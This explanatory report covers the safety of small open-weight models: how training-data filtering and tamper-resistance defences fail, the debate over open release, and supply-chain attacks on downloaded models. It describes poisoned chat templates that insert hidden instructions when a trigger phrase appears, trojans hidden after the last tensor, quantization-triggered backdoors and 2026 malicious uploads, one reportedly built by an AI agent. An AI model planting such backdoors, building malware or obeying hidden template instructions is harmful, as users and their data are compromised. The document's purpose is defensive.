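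### Where filtering fails

When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a short scientific summary containing the answer to each question, the models answered well. Someone with a search tool or the right paper can thus supply the information left out of training. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

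Filtering has also been less reliable at preventing harmful behavior than at removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project, which had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data to make them safer. The filtered models did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn either from almost any text.

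If they are right, filtering training data helps least with the harms that small models are most able to cause. It could keep details of virology out of a model small enough to run on a phone, but such a model probably couldn't have used them well anyway. It would do little to prevent scams or encouragement of self-harm.

Results also depend on how developers filter the training data. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt, in gpt-oss, was ineffective, and that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why. Removing an entire field of science seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. Nobody knows whether filtering out hacking knowledge can work without also removing what defenders need, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

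### Training a model to resist alteration

Some developers try to make safeguards harder to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced an early method that simulates attacks on the weights during training, so that the model learns to keep its safeguards despite them. The method is also meant to let users fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, and the paper reported that they could still fine-tune it on economics.

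The protection was weaker than it first looked. O'Brien and colleagues report that in later tests, the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that a defense withstands thousands of hostile examples or more, but when other researchers attack it, even the best defenses withstand only several hundred steps. Defensive prompts also proved weaker when outside teams attacked them.

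*Safety Anchor* suggests that earlier defenses have failed because a large network has many internal routes to the same answer, so blocking some leaves others open. Its method instead focuses on the last step of the model's computation. Given the earlier failures, developers should wait for outside tests before relying on it. *SGT* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents another new defense, still calls lasting protection against malicious fine-tuning an unresolved challenge.

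Common tests would at least make the claims comparable. *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models. It measures the models' remaining abilities as well as their harmfulness, because a model that agreed to everything but could no longer answer competently would otherwise look extremely dangerous. A defense called Triplet often performed best. Chat training affected how well models resisted tampering, but the trends were opposite in Llama 3 and Qwen3, so a developer can't assume that a result for one family holds for another.

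Most of this research concerns fine-tuning, but a hostile deployer has easier options. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study, tested tampering that needs no training at all on three open models, two of them with under 2 billion parameters:

- Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary chat model.
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining data.
- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, which is meant to ruin the model's general abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

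The researchers used the control anyone has over a model on their own machine. In some tests they controlled the text around the request, and in others they interfered with the model's internal numbers. Harmful answers increased substantially, even from models with safeguards against fine-tuning. Safeguards that make a model self-destruct when it is fine-tuned do little against someone who attacks it without fine-tuning.

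Tamper resistance is only as good as the easiest way around it. If one attack takes 17 hours and another takes ten minutes, an attacker needs only ten minutes. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge holds up better, because a quick attack has nothing to release. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that interfering with their filtered models' internal numbers raised scores on one version of the test, though not on the version where the models couldn't compare the options. They suspect that the models had found a way to guess.

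It is even easier to download a different model whose safeguards have already been removed. Thousands are available, so a perfectly tamper-resistant Llama would hardly inconvenience someone who could use another model of similar ability.

### What open weights make possible

Open weights help attackers, but they also let researchers study small models properly. Kaya could separate the pattern of rounding errors from their size only because the weights were available to alter. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can test only what it lets them access. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available. But researchers aren't always free to test a model they can download. Casper and colleagues add that some large developers hinder good-faith safety testing with license terms or technical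 obstacles.

For the school, the main benefit besides privacy is control. No company can raise the price, change the model's behavior in the middle of term or shut it down. This is an upside of the fact that nobody can recall a model once it has been released.

Outsiders can also repair an open model without asking permission. RealSafe-R1-1.5B, for example, is a repaired version of DeepSeek's small reasoning model. Anyone can use it, but users of the original don't have to switch.

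The economic benefits are harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open models, so they inferred the gains from research on open science and open-source software.

### The argument over release

The debate intensified in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter against restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signers admit that developers lose control of open weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue, however, that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also say that open models let many teams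 find and fix weaknesses and give defenders tools to match those of attackers.

This argument is strongest for software security, where defenders can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone attacks. It is weaker for biology, because defenders can't patch human bodies the way they patch software. Even if the many teams fix a model, the fix may not reach most of its copies.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied that the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, which they could do without releasing any weights. He also fears that people will use models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access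 to closed models and many of the signers sell chips, computing or services for running open ones.

The two positions differ little on today's small models. Few of these models would count as dangerous on Amodei's test, and the companies that signed the letter want them released. The disagreement will matter when a small model has a dangerous capability and someone has to decide where to draw the line and who does the testing. The Safety Gap results suggest that testing a model with its refusals intact would miss most of the relevant risk.

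Hedlin also opposes a ban, because it would leave the world to choose among Chinese open models, some of them less safe. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for safety and performance. But a safer American model doesn't stop anyone from downloading a less safe one, and developers don't yet have a safeguard that reliably survives tampering. The lack of such a safeguard is partly a reason to spend the money, since, as Casper and colleagues point out, private companies have little incentive to do the research.

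It isn't certain that Chinese developers will keep releasing their models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping, in a July 2026 speech, called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed with tiers, in which a developer opens a model only as far as it can show that the risks are manageable. They argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety, and that waiting for one could be a serious mistake. But nobody can prove that a model will never do harm, so without a test fixed in advance, this reasoning could be used to block almost any release. They acknowledge that one company can publish what another has judged too dangerous, which is why they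 want common standards. Tiers based on parameter count would be easy to apply but would soon be out of date.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also offer limited access to a model on its own servers before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, correct the safeguards or cancel the release. None of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' review mentioned staging a release this way. Serving a small model for a trial of a few weeks would cost little.

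A trial ahead of the release lets the developer fix faults before anyone downloads the weights, although the final release is just as irreversible as an immediate one. The trial will be less effective at revealing deliberate misuse, since people who know that the developer is watching can wait for the download.

Casper and colleagues also consider giving people only part of a model, or a locked version of it. The developer could keep some of the layers on its own server, but then the model wouldn't work offline, generating each token would require an exchange with the server, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing part. Tying a model to approved hardware would exclude most ordinary devices. The developer could also release the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, fewer than most small models have. All of these would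 make a small open model much less useful to the school.

### Compared with what?

Many defenders of open release say that critics ask the wrong question. What matters, on this view, is marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, books and existing models:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

This is a strong argument for most small models today, because anyone who wants harmful advice can already download a larger and more capable model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if one of their filtered models can give dangerous information only after a search tool finds it, the person could have used the search tool directly.

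Casper and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Experts search better than beginners, so a model that knows the subject might help beginners find and understand things they would have missed. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has tested this directly in large models. They also regard the added risk of open models over closed ones as unresolved.

The baseline for measuring marginal risk also shifts as new models are released. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who attempt some harmful project succeed with existing tools, and that a new small model raises this to 21 (the numbers are invented). The marginal risk looks negligible. If nine more releases each add one success, the total reaches 30, which is 50 percent more than at the start, yet each developer could truthfully say that its model added at most 5 percent. To notice the increase, developers would have to compare every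 new model with the tools available on some fixed date, not just with the models already on the hub.

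## How can a downloaded model carry an attack, and how can it be checked?

When the school's technician downloaded a quantized copy of Llama, the school had to trust the volunteer who made the copy as well as Meta. People who run GGUF files rely heavily on such volunteers, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Anyone with an account on the hub can offer such a file, and there are four places in it where an attack can sit:

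- Code that runs while the model loads can steal passwords or take over the computer before the model has answered a single question.
- The chat template can add instructions to a conversation that the user never sees.
- Unused bytes in the file can hold a malicious program, which does nothing until something else starts it.
- The weights can contain a backdoor, so that the model misbehaves when a trigger appears.

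### What each file format prevents

PyTorch, the library most researchers use to train models, traditionally saved them with pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that start programs. Opening the file can therefore run an attacker's code. *Models Are Codes* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured malicious code on model hubs. Rapid7, a security company, found attackers using pickle files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, which let someone else control the computer. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block such code by default.

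Safetensors is a newer format that stores only numbers and a header listing each tensor, or block of weights, and its position in the file. The loader rejects a file if the listed tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end. But the format covers only the weights. The chat template is in a separate file in the same folder, which can also contain Python code that the loading program will run if the user allows it.

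A GGUF file, such as the school's copy, begins with a header and metadata, which include the chat template, followed by a table of tensors and then the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts that the header and table point to, so they ignore anything after the last tensor and give no warning.

| Format | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (.bin, .pth) | Nothing by itself | Code in the weights file, extra Python files, the template, backdoored weights |
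| Safetensors | Code in the weights file, unread bytes at the end | Extra Python files, the template, backdoored weights |
| GGUF | Code in the weights file | Unread bytes at the end, the template, backdoored weights |

These protections also depend on the program that reads the file. Most chat templates are written in a programming language called Jinja2, and GGUF software generally runs them in a restricted engine where they can only produce text. In 2024, however, a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a Python version of llama.cpp, let a template run any code. An update fixed the flaw.

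### Poisoned chat templates

A template that can only produce text can still do a lot of harm, because that text is what the model reads. Fogel and colleagues studied an attacker who takes an honest GGUF file, changes only the template and uploads the result. If T is the honest template and m is the conversation, the poisoned template T′ produces:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

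T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here τ is a trigger phrase and π is a hidden instruction. The instruction goes before the deployer's system prompt, where models are most likely to follow it. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so the model's answers are also the same. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

The researchers tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the honest or the poisoned template and with or without the phrase. Neither the phrase nor the poisoned template alone reduced accuracy much, but together they cut average accuracy from 90 to 15 percent. The table gives the results for some of the smaller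 models and one large one.

| Model | Correct with honest template | Correct with poisoned template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 17% |
| Phi-4-mini | 90% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97% | 0.2% |

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. A pupil would have no reason to doubt one model's claims that the capital of Australia is Sydney and that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor. His father actually wanted him to become a priest.

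The attack worked better on larger Llama models. Fogel and colleagues think this is because models that follow instructions well also follow hidden ones well, though they note that they found only a correlation. Goal Prioritization, the defensive prompt with two worked examples, also worked better on larger models, probably for the same reason.

In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. On average, the models included a visible link 90 percent of the time and one hidden in a web page comment 81 percent. The researchers repeated their tests on three models with four programs for running models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results differed by less than 5 percent on average, since all four programs run whatever template is in the file. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that puts the hidden instruction after the system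 prompt instead of before it.

The school's other defenses would probably miss this. A classifier that checks prompts receives only the pupil's harmless question, because the template adds the instruction afterwards. A classifier that checks answers for dangerous content won't flag a wrong date.

The danger is greater if the model is an agent, one that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Fogel and colleagues put a poisoned template in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and had it shop on a mock website. In all four trials that reached the checkout, it sent the invented card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. In a larger test of agents, the hidden instruction took control of Mistral-8B in 61 percent of tasks and Qwen3-8B in 19 percent. A defense that marks outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden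 instruction doesn't come from outside text.

### The malicious models of 2026

Poisoned templates were known only from laboratory demonstrations until November 2026. Malspark, a security project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Düzgün (2026) published the results the next day in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by then. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

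All five repositories offered "uncensored" models, whose makers say they have removed the refusals. People who want such a model can't get it from the original developer, so they are used to downloading from strangers.

An account called Mir2k combined two hiding places in one attack. On November 22 and 24, it uploaded two models with clean templates and a Windows trojan after the last tensor. On November 26, it replaced the templates with ones that made the model start every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Loading the model and chatting with it were harmless as long as the user didn't run the command. People who had downloaded the files before November 26 had the trojan on their disks but not the template that produced the command.

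The other account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Whenever a message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling the model to download and run a script. Pupils would type those words many times a day, but the homework assistant can only write text, so it couldn't have carried out the instruction. An agent with command-line access might have done so. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

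Earlier attacks that year relied on code that runs during loading. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes one from March. The repository held only a 10-kilobyte pickle file and no model. Opening the file gave an attacker control of the computer. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not finished checking.

A much larger campaign started in September. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (roughly, "They wanted to run Qwen2 but ran a crypto farm"). Most downloads were of one supposed test version of Qwen2, which again contained no model. It installed a program that used the server's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. The attack worked only if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, a setting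 that lets a model's own Python code run.

Pluto Security found the first group of repositories because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts after reports, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

On November 24, another security company, JFrog, found a fake Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, a smaller version of the school's model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the fake, though nobody has identified the person directing the agent. The upload had three ways to run its code: Python files, pickle files and a template that tried to break out of its restricted engine. The code collected passwords and keys from the computer and posted them to the attacker's page on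 Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake model, with no weights or pickle files, which triggered no warning on the hub.

The table shows how long each group of models stayed up.

| Case | Where the harm was | Uploaded | Downloads | Removed from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
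| Fake Qwen2 with a pickle file | Code run while loading | Late March | 108 | After its discovery on March 30 |
| Fake Qwen2 models found by Pluto Security | Code run while loading | From September | Over 32,000 | In stages; the main model by October 31, when a copy was still online |
| Fake Llama found by JFrog, and related uploads | Code run while loading, template | November 24 | No known victims | November 24 |
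| Mir2k | Unused bytes, template | November 22 and 24 | 1,946 by November 27 | By November 28 |
| timdedid | Template | November 21 and 22 | 482 by November 27 | By November 28 |

The last two groups of models were still online when Malspark published its report, so their removal dates come from people who checked later. Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face had disabled all five and that total downloads had reached 2,807. Cornelißen (2026) confirmed this on November 29 in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, but found that a copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads.

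Five models in 3.27 million is only about one in 650,000. But the scan checked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so it would have missed a backdoor in the weights, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in the weights can have the same effect as a poisoned template. Fogel and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a model so that, whenever a trigger appeared, it acted as if its input contained an extra instruction. Other researchers have put backdoors into models by poisoning the training data or editing the weights directly.

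Fogel and colleagues say these attacks are harder than changing a template, because the attacker needs access to the training process. That requirement protects Meta's original Llama fairly well but not derivative models, since anyone can fine-tune an open model and upload the result.

The extra lines in a template are plain text, so a careful reader can see what they do. A backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter model can't be read this way because it is spread over some of the model's 3 billion numbers.

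An attacker can make a backdoor that appears only after quantization, which rounds a model's weights. Just as 0.26 and 0.34 both round to 0.3, many different full-precision models round to the same quantized model. An attacker can therefore publish full-precision weights that behave well in every test but round to weights that don't. Kaya's experiments showed that the pattern of rounding errors can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but in this attack somebody chooses the pattern deliberately.

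Tests of the full-precision model would not reveal such a backdoor, so the school has to test the exact copy it will run. It can also make its own copy by quantizing Meta's release with a standard program. The school would then no longer rely on the volunteer's copy, and the attack would work only if Meta's own weights were malicious.

### Checking where a model came from

The technician can start by checking who published the file. Cornelißen recommends following a link from the developer's own website instead of searching the hub for the model's name, since anybody can put "Llama" in a name. If the developer offers an official GGUF file, the technician should use it. Otherwise, the technician should check how long the volunteer's account has been active and whether the volunteer explains how the file was made. Mir2k would have failed this check because the account was new, and 12 of its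 14 repositories were empty and named after models people were expecting, such as "Qwen4-27B".

Download counts are poor evidence that a model is safe, since the most popular fake Qwen2 was downloaded 28,412 times. An uploader's good reputation isn't proof either, because an attacker can take over a respected account, and an honest volunteer can quantize a model without noticing that someone else put a backdoor in it.

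Next, the technician should record the exact version, because the owner of a repository can change its files at any time. Each change, called a commit, has an identifier that the technician can give the download program to fetch that version. The technician should also record the file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one byte produces a different hash.

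Pinning a version protects against later changes. Someone who had pinned Mir2k's first upload would never have received the template with the command, but would still have had the trojan on disk, because a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed, not that it was safe to begin with.

A hash also has to come from somewhere trustworthy. If the technician reads it from the same page as the file, an intruder who can replace one can replace the other. (When attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company saw no evidence that they had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).)

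A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces the file can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Standards for ordinary software, such as SLSA, also call for a signed record of how a program was built, from source code to finished file.

The technician will rarely find a signature to check. Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they were made. Meta's signature on the original Llama wouldn't cover the quantized copy, so the volunteer would have to sign the copy too, ideally along with a statement of which original and program they used. Even then, Mir2k could have signed its trojan, because a signature only identifies the signer.

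### Checking the file

The file format is the easiest thing to check, because the extension usually shows it. The technician should choose safetensors or GGUF and avoid pickle. If a pickle file is unavoidable, the technician should load it with PyTorch 2.6 or later and leave the default protection on. These steps block code hidden in the weights file but not an attack in the template.

People who load models with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, should also leave `trust_remote_code` off. Turning it on lets the library run code written by whoever published the model. The first large-scale study of this practice, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026), found the setting on several hubs besides Hugging Face. The school can avoid the issue by running a GGUF file in a program such as Ollama, which doesn't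 use a model's Python files.

Turning the setting off hasn't always been enough. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code even when users had refused permission (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x (Tarre, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026). Users therefore have to keep the software up to date as well as turn the setting off.

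The template has to be checked separately. Fogel and colleagues published a program that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows every line that differs. If the technician compares the volunteer's template with an official one, a poisoned block will appear as an unexplained addition. But many differences are harmless, because volunteers fix bugs in templates and organizations add their own instructions, so somebody has to read the differences and decide whether they are malicious.

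A simpler option is to ignore the template in the file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) recommends starting the model with a separate template that somebody has already reviewed, which llama.cpp allows with one option. The school could use Meta's official template with the volunteer's weights, so that any template in the volunteer's file would have no effect.

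People rely on scanning more than any other check, but it performed poorly in 2026. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploads, including ones from JFrog and Protect AI, to look for known malware and unsafe pickle files. They did not flag the most popular fake Qwen2, whose harmful part was ordinary Python code, or the poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded as a test and later removed. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. At 4 bits per parameter, that excludes any model with more than about 4 billion parameters.

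A scanner made for GGUF files can do better. Malspark released one called gguf-radar, which checks the template and looks for hidden bytes without running anything. Finding hidden bytes at the end takes only arithmetic:

Extra bytes = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last tensor, counted from that start)

If the weights start at byte 8 million and the last tensor ends 1,900 million bytes later, the file should be 1,908 million bytes long. If it is 1,920 million bytes long, 12 million bytes are unaccounted for, about the size of Mir2k's trojan. This test works even if the attacker has compressed or encrypted the program, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the contents. Mir2k compressed one of its two copies, which hid it from scanners that look for familiar patterns.

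Templates are harder to scan. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for three things together: a loop over the messages, a test for a particular phrase in the user's message, and a system instruction that depends on the test. Harmless templates use each of these, but rarely all three with suspicious wording. An attacker who knows the rule can disguise the phrase or split up the steps. The rule could also raise too many false alarms. Malspark's scan examined 572,184 templates, so a rule that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would have produced about 570 false alarms in addition to the five real ones.

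### The first run, and what it can't show

The technician should first run the model on a computer that has no internet connection and holds no passwords or pupils' work. If loading the model runs hidden code, that code can't steal those files or send data over the internet. The technician can also check whether the program tries to connect to anything, since a model that only writes text doesn't need a connection.

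Some malware doesn't act until it is outside a test environment. Mir2k's trojan checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers use for such tests, before it continued. Poisoned templates and backdoored weights can also stay inactive during a test, since the technician doesn't know what triggers them.

Sending the model a few hundred test questions reveals an attack only if one of them contains the trigger and somebody notices that the answer is wrong. Suppose the trigger is a common phrase that appears in one question in 1,000. With 300 realistic questions, the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. If it appears in one question in a million, the chance is 0.03 percent.

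This hardly matters for a template, because the technician can read or replace it, but there is no such alternative for the weights. A model with a backdoor can come from an established account, match its published hash, carry a valid signature, use a safe format, contain no extra code, have Meta's own template and pass every scan, because none of these checks tests what the model has learned. Comparing the quantized copy with the original on the same questions, as the school should do anyway, may reveal a general loss of safety but probably not a behavior triggered only by a rare phrase.

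The school can limit the damage by not giving the homework assistant a command line, an internet connection or access to pupils' records, none of which it needs. A backdoor can then still make it give bad answers, but can't use it to steal anything.

### Which checks can others reuse?

A second school that uses the same model doesn't have to repeat all this work. If the first school's technician publishes the commit and hash of the file that passed, the second school can download that file and confirm the hash in seconds. It doesn't need to test whether the result transfers, as it would with a defensive prompt, because the file is identical. It only has to trust that the first technician checked properly.

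Hashes of bad files are just as easy to share. Cornelißen identified the copy in Ollama's library without downloading the model, by comparing its listed hash with the one Malspark had published. But an attacker can give a file a new hash by changing one byte. Security companies therefore also publish detection rules, written in a language called YARA, that describe patterns shared by several versions of a malicious file. JFrog released two for the fake Llama and related uploads, and Malspark released four. These rules catch close variants of known attacks but not new kinds of attack.

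A list of reviewed templates may be the best defense to share. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026, but these contained only 3,130 different templates. If reading one took 10 minutes, volunteers could read them all in about 520 hours of work and publish the hashes of the harmless ones. Any program that loads a GGUF file could then check the file's template against the list and warn the user if it isn't there. New templates would keep appearing, but each would need only one review, however many files contained it.

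A shared template can also carry a defense. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that mark the user's text as untrusted and remove any fake role markers from it. Combined with a safety prompt, these templates raised models' refusal rate for jailbreaks by an average of 12.5 percent. No model refused any of the harmless test questions, but these were simple factual questions, which models rarely refuse.

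Open scanners let people repeat each other's checks instead of trusting the results. gguf-radar finds hidden bytes and can write a new GGUF file without them, leaving the weights unchanged. If two schools clean the same file with the same version of the program, they should get identical files, which they can confirm by comparing hashes. Because the weights are unchanged, the new file still contains any backdoor in them and anything hidden in their least significant digits, where researchers showed in 2021 that malware can fit.

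The scanner, gguf-radar, is itself a program from the internet. Cornelißen hadn't tested it and noted that its repository was two days old, and so advised readers to look through the code and run the scanner on an isolated machine.

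## How well does the community find, fix and withdraw faulty models?

Lists of reviewed templates and open scanners are useful only if people keep them up to date and act on the findings. Supporters of open-source software have long argued that openness makes this likely, most famously in the programmer Eric Raymond's claim in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Open models have plenty of users, and outsiders find many of their faults, but the community is much worse at repairing those faults and getting the repairs to everyone who runs a copy.

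### What carries over from open-source software

Anyone can download an open model and test it without asking permission. Most of what the public knows about the faults of small models comes from such tests, including Wang and colleagues' test of 59 models. The files that come with the weights are also much like ordinary software. If a volunteer corrects a line in a chat template, others can copy the correction the same day.

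Model weights are harder to inspect than code. A programmer who finds a bug can usually point to the lines responsible, but someone testing a model can only show that it answers a particular harmful question. To fix the model, the developer normally has to train it further and then check that the new training hasn't broken something else.

Test results can also be hard to reproduce. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 snapshots of fine-tuned models. Models trained identically except for the random seed could get different safety scores. A developer who reruns someone else's test may therefore miss the fault, and a better score after a repair may be due to chance.

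Outsiders also have less and less material for tracing a fault to its cause. Models with public training data fell from 79 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

### One flaw in three models

In a hypothetical case, a tester finds that Llama-3.2-3B gives dangerous advice to pupils who describe self-harm as part of a story. By then, a teacher has fine-tuned the model on math lessons, a volunteer has quantized the teacher's version, and another school is running the quantized copy.

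The tester reports the fault to Meta, which retrains the model and publishes new weights, but this doesn't update the school's copy. The teacher first has to fine-tune the new Llama on the same lessons, which requires having kept the lessons and the settings. Then the volunteer has to quantize the result, and the school has to download it. If each of the three independently has a 0.7 probability of completing their step, the chance that the fix reaches the school is 0.7³, or 34 percent.

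Ordinary software has a better system for tracking flaws than language models have. A serious software flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, which programs can look up to warn developers whose products contain the faulty component. A weakness in a model's refusals seldom gets one, so people using the model may never hear of it.

The tester also can't assume that the math tutor has the flaw. Fine-tuning may have reduced or worsened the flaw, and so may quantization, as Kaya's experiments with rounding errors showed. If the fine-tuning caused the flaw, Meta has nothing to repair, and the school has to reach a teacher whose name may not appear on the volunteer's page.

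A popular model can have hundreds of derivatives. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face tagged as derivatives of four parent models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

### What derivatives inherit

Han and Takahashi compared a dozen of these models with the chat models in their families on 15 public test sets. Their safety score is 100 minus the average ASR, so a fall of 5 points means that another 5 in every 100 attacks succeed, on average. The table shows how many points seven derivatives differ from their parents. A minus sign means the derivative is worse.

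| Derivative | Parent | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama-3.2-1B | −14 | −1 | −12 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama-3.2-1B | −6 | −2 | −12 |
| code-instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | −3 | +13 | −12 |
| Abliterated | Llama-3.2-1B | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | +6 | −1 | −5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen3-1.7B | −13 | −9 | −17 |
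| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen3-1.7B | +18 | −30 | −1 |

On average, the eight models in the Llama group scored 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's chat model. One of the eight is the base model that Meta trained into that chat model. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points, and without Aegis-SFT-DPO as well, it is just over 1 point. The four Qwen derivatives were slightly safer than their parent on average, but one was much less safe and another refused far more requests of all kinds.

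A model's name is a poor guide to its safety. The maker of the "abliterated" Llama supposedly removed the model's refusals, yet its safety score fell by only 2 points. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't represent the hub as a whole.

Other studies also find that the effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on the parent model and the method. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that safety neither rose nor fell consistently when it pooled its fine-tuned models. Gemma models became less safe in all 11 categories of harm, while Llama models kept their safety best. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often raised the attack success rate across five model families. A parent's good test result is therefore weak evidence that any particular derivative is safe, and each derivative needs its own test.

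### One patch for a whole family

A fix might not have to pass through every model in a chain of derivatives. Han and Takahashi made a small file of weight changes from each parent model and added it to all of that parent's derivatives without retraining them. Computing the changes took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, and users can remove the patch.

In the Llama group, the patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the models had lost. It closed about 55 percent of the overall gap, which also counts help with cyberattacks, refusals of harmless requests and general knowledge. In the Qwen group it closed about 36 percent, and safety gains more often reduced usefulness. The reusable patch in *SafeGene* also lowered the attack success rate, while task accuracy stayed about the same (90.12 percent, compared with 90.06 before the patch).

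With such a patch, the school wouldn't have to wait for the teacher to repeat the fine-tuning. But the patch strengthens refusals in general, so it might not stop the dangerous advice in stories. Han and Takahashi didn't test it against adaptive attacks, and they warn that publishing such files could also help people weaken a model. Somebody still has to add the patch to each derivative or tell its users to do so.

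### What the documentation leaves out

To tell whether a fault in Llama might affect a model, a user has to know that the model is derived from Llama. This information belongs on the model card, the page that describes a model on the hub.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6 percent had a model card, 75.2 percent had some safety information, and 21.2 percent had an acceptable-use policy. The safety information was often just a warning that the model might produce harmful content, without describing any testing.

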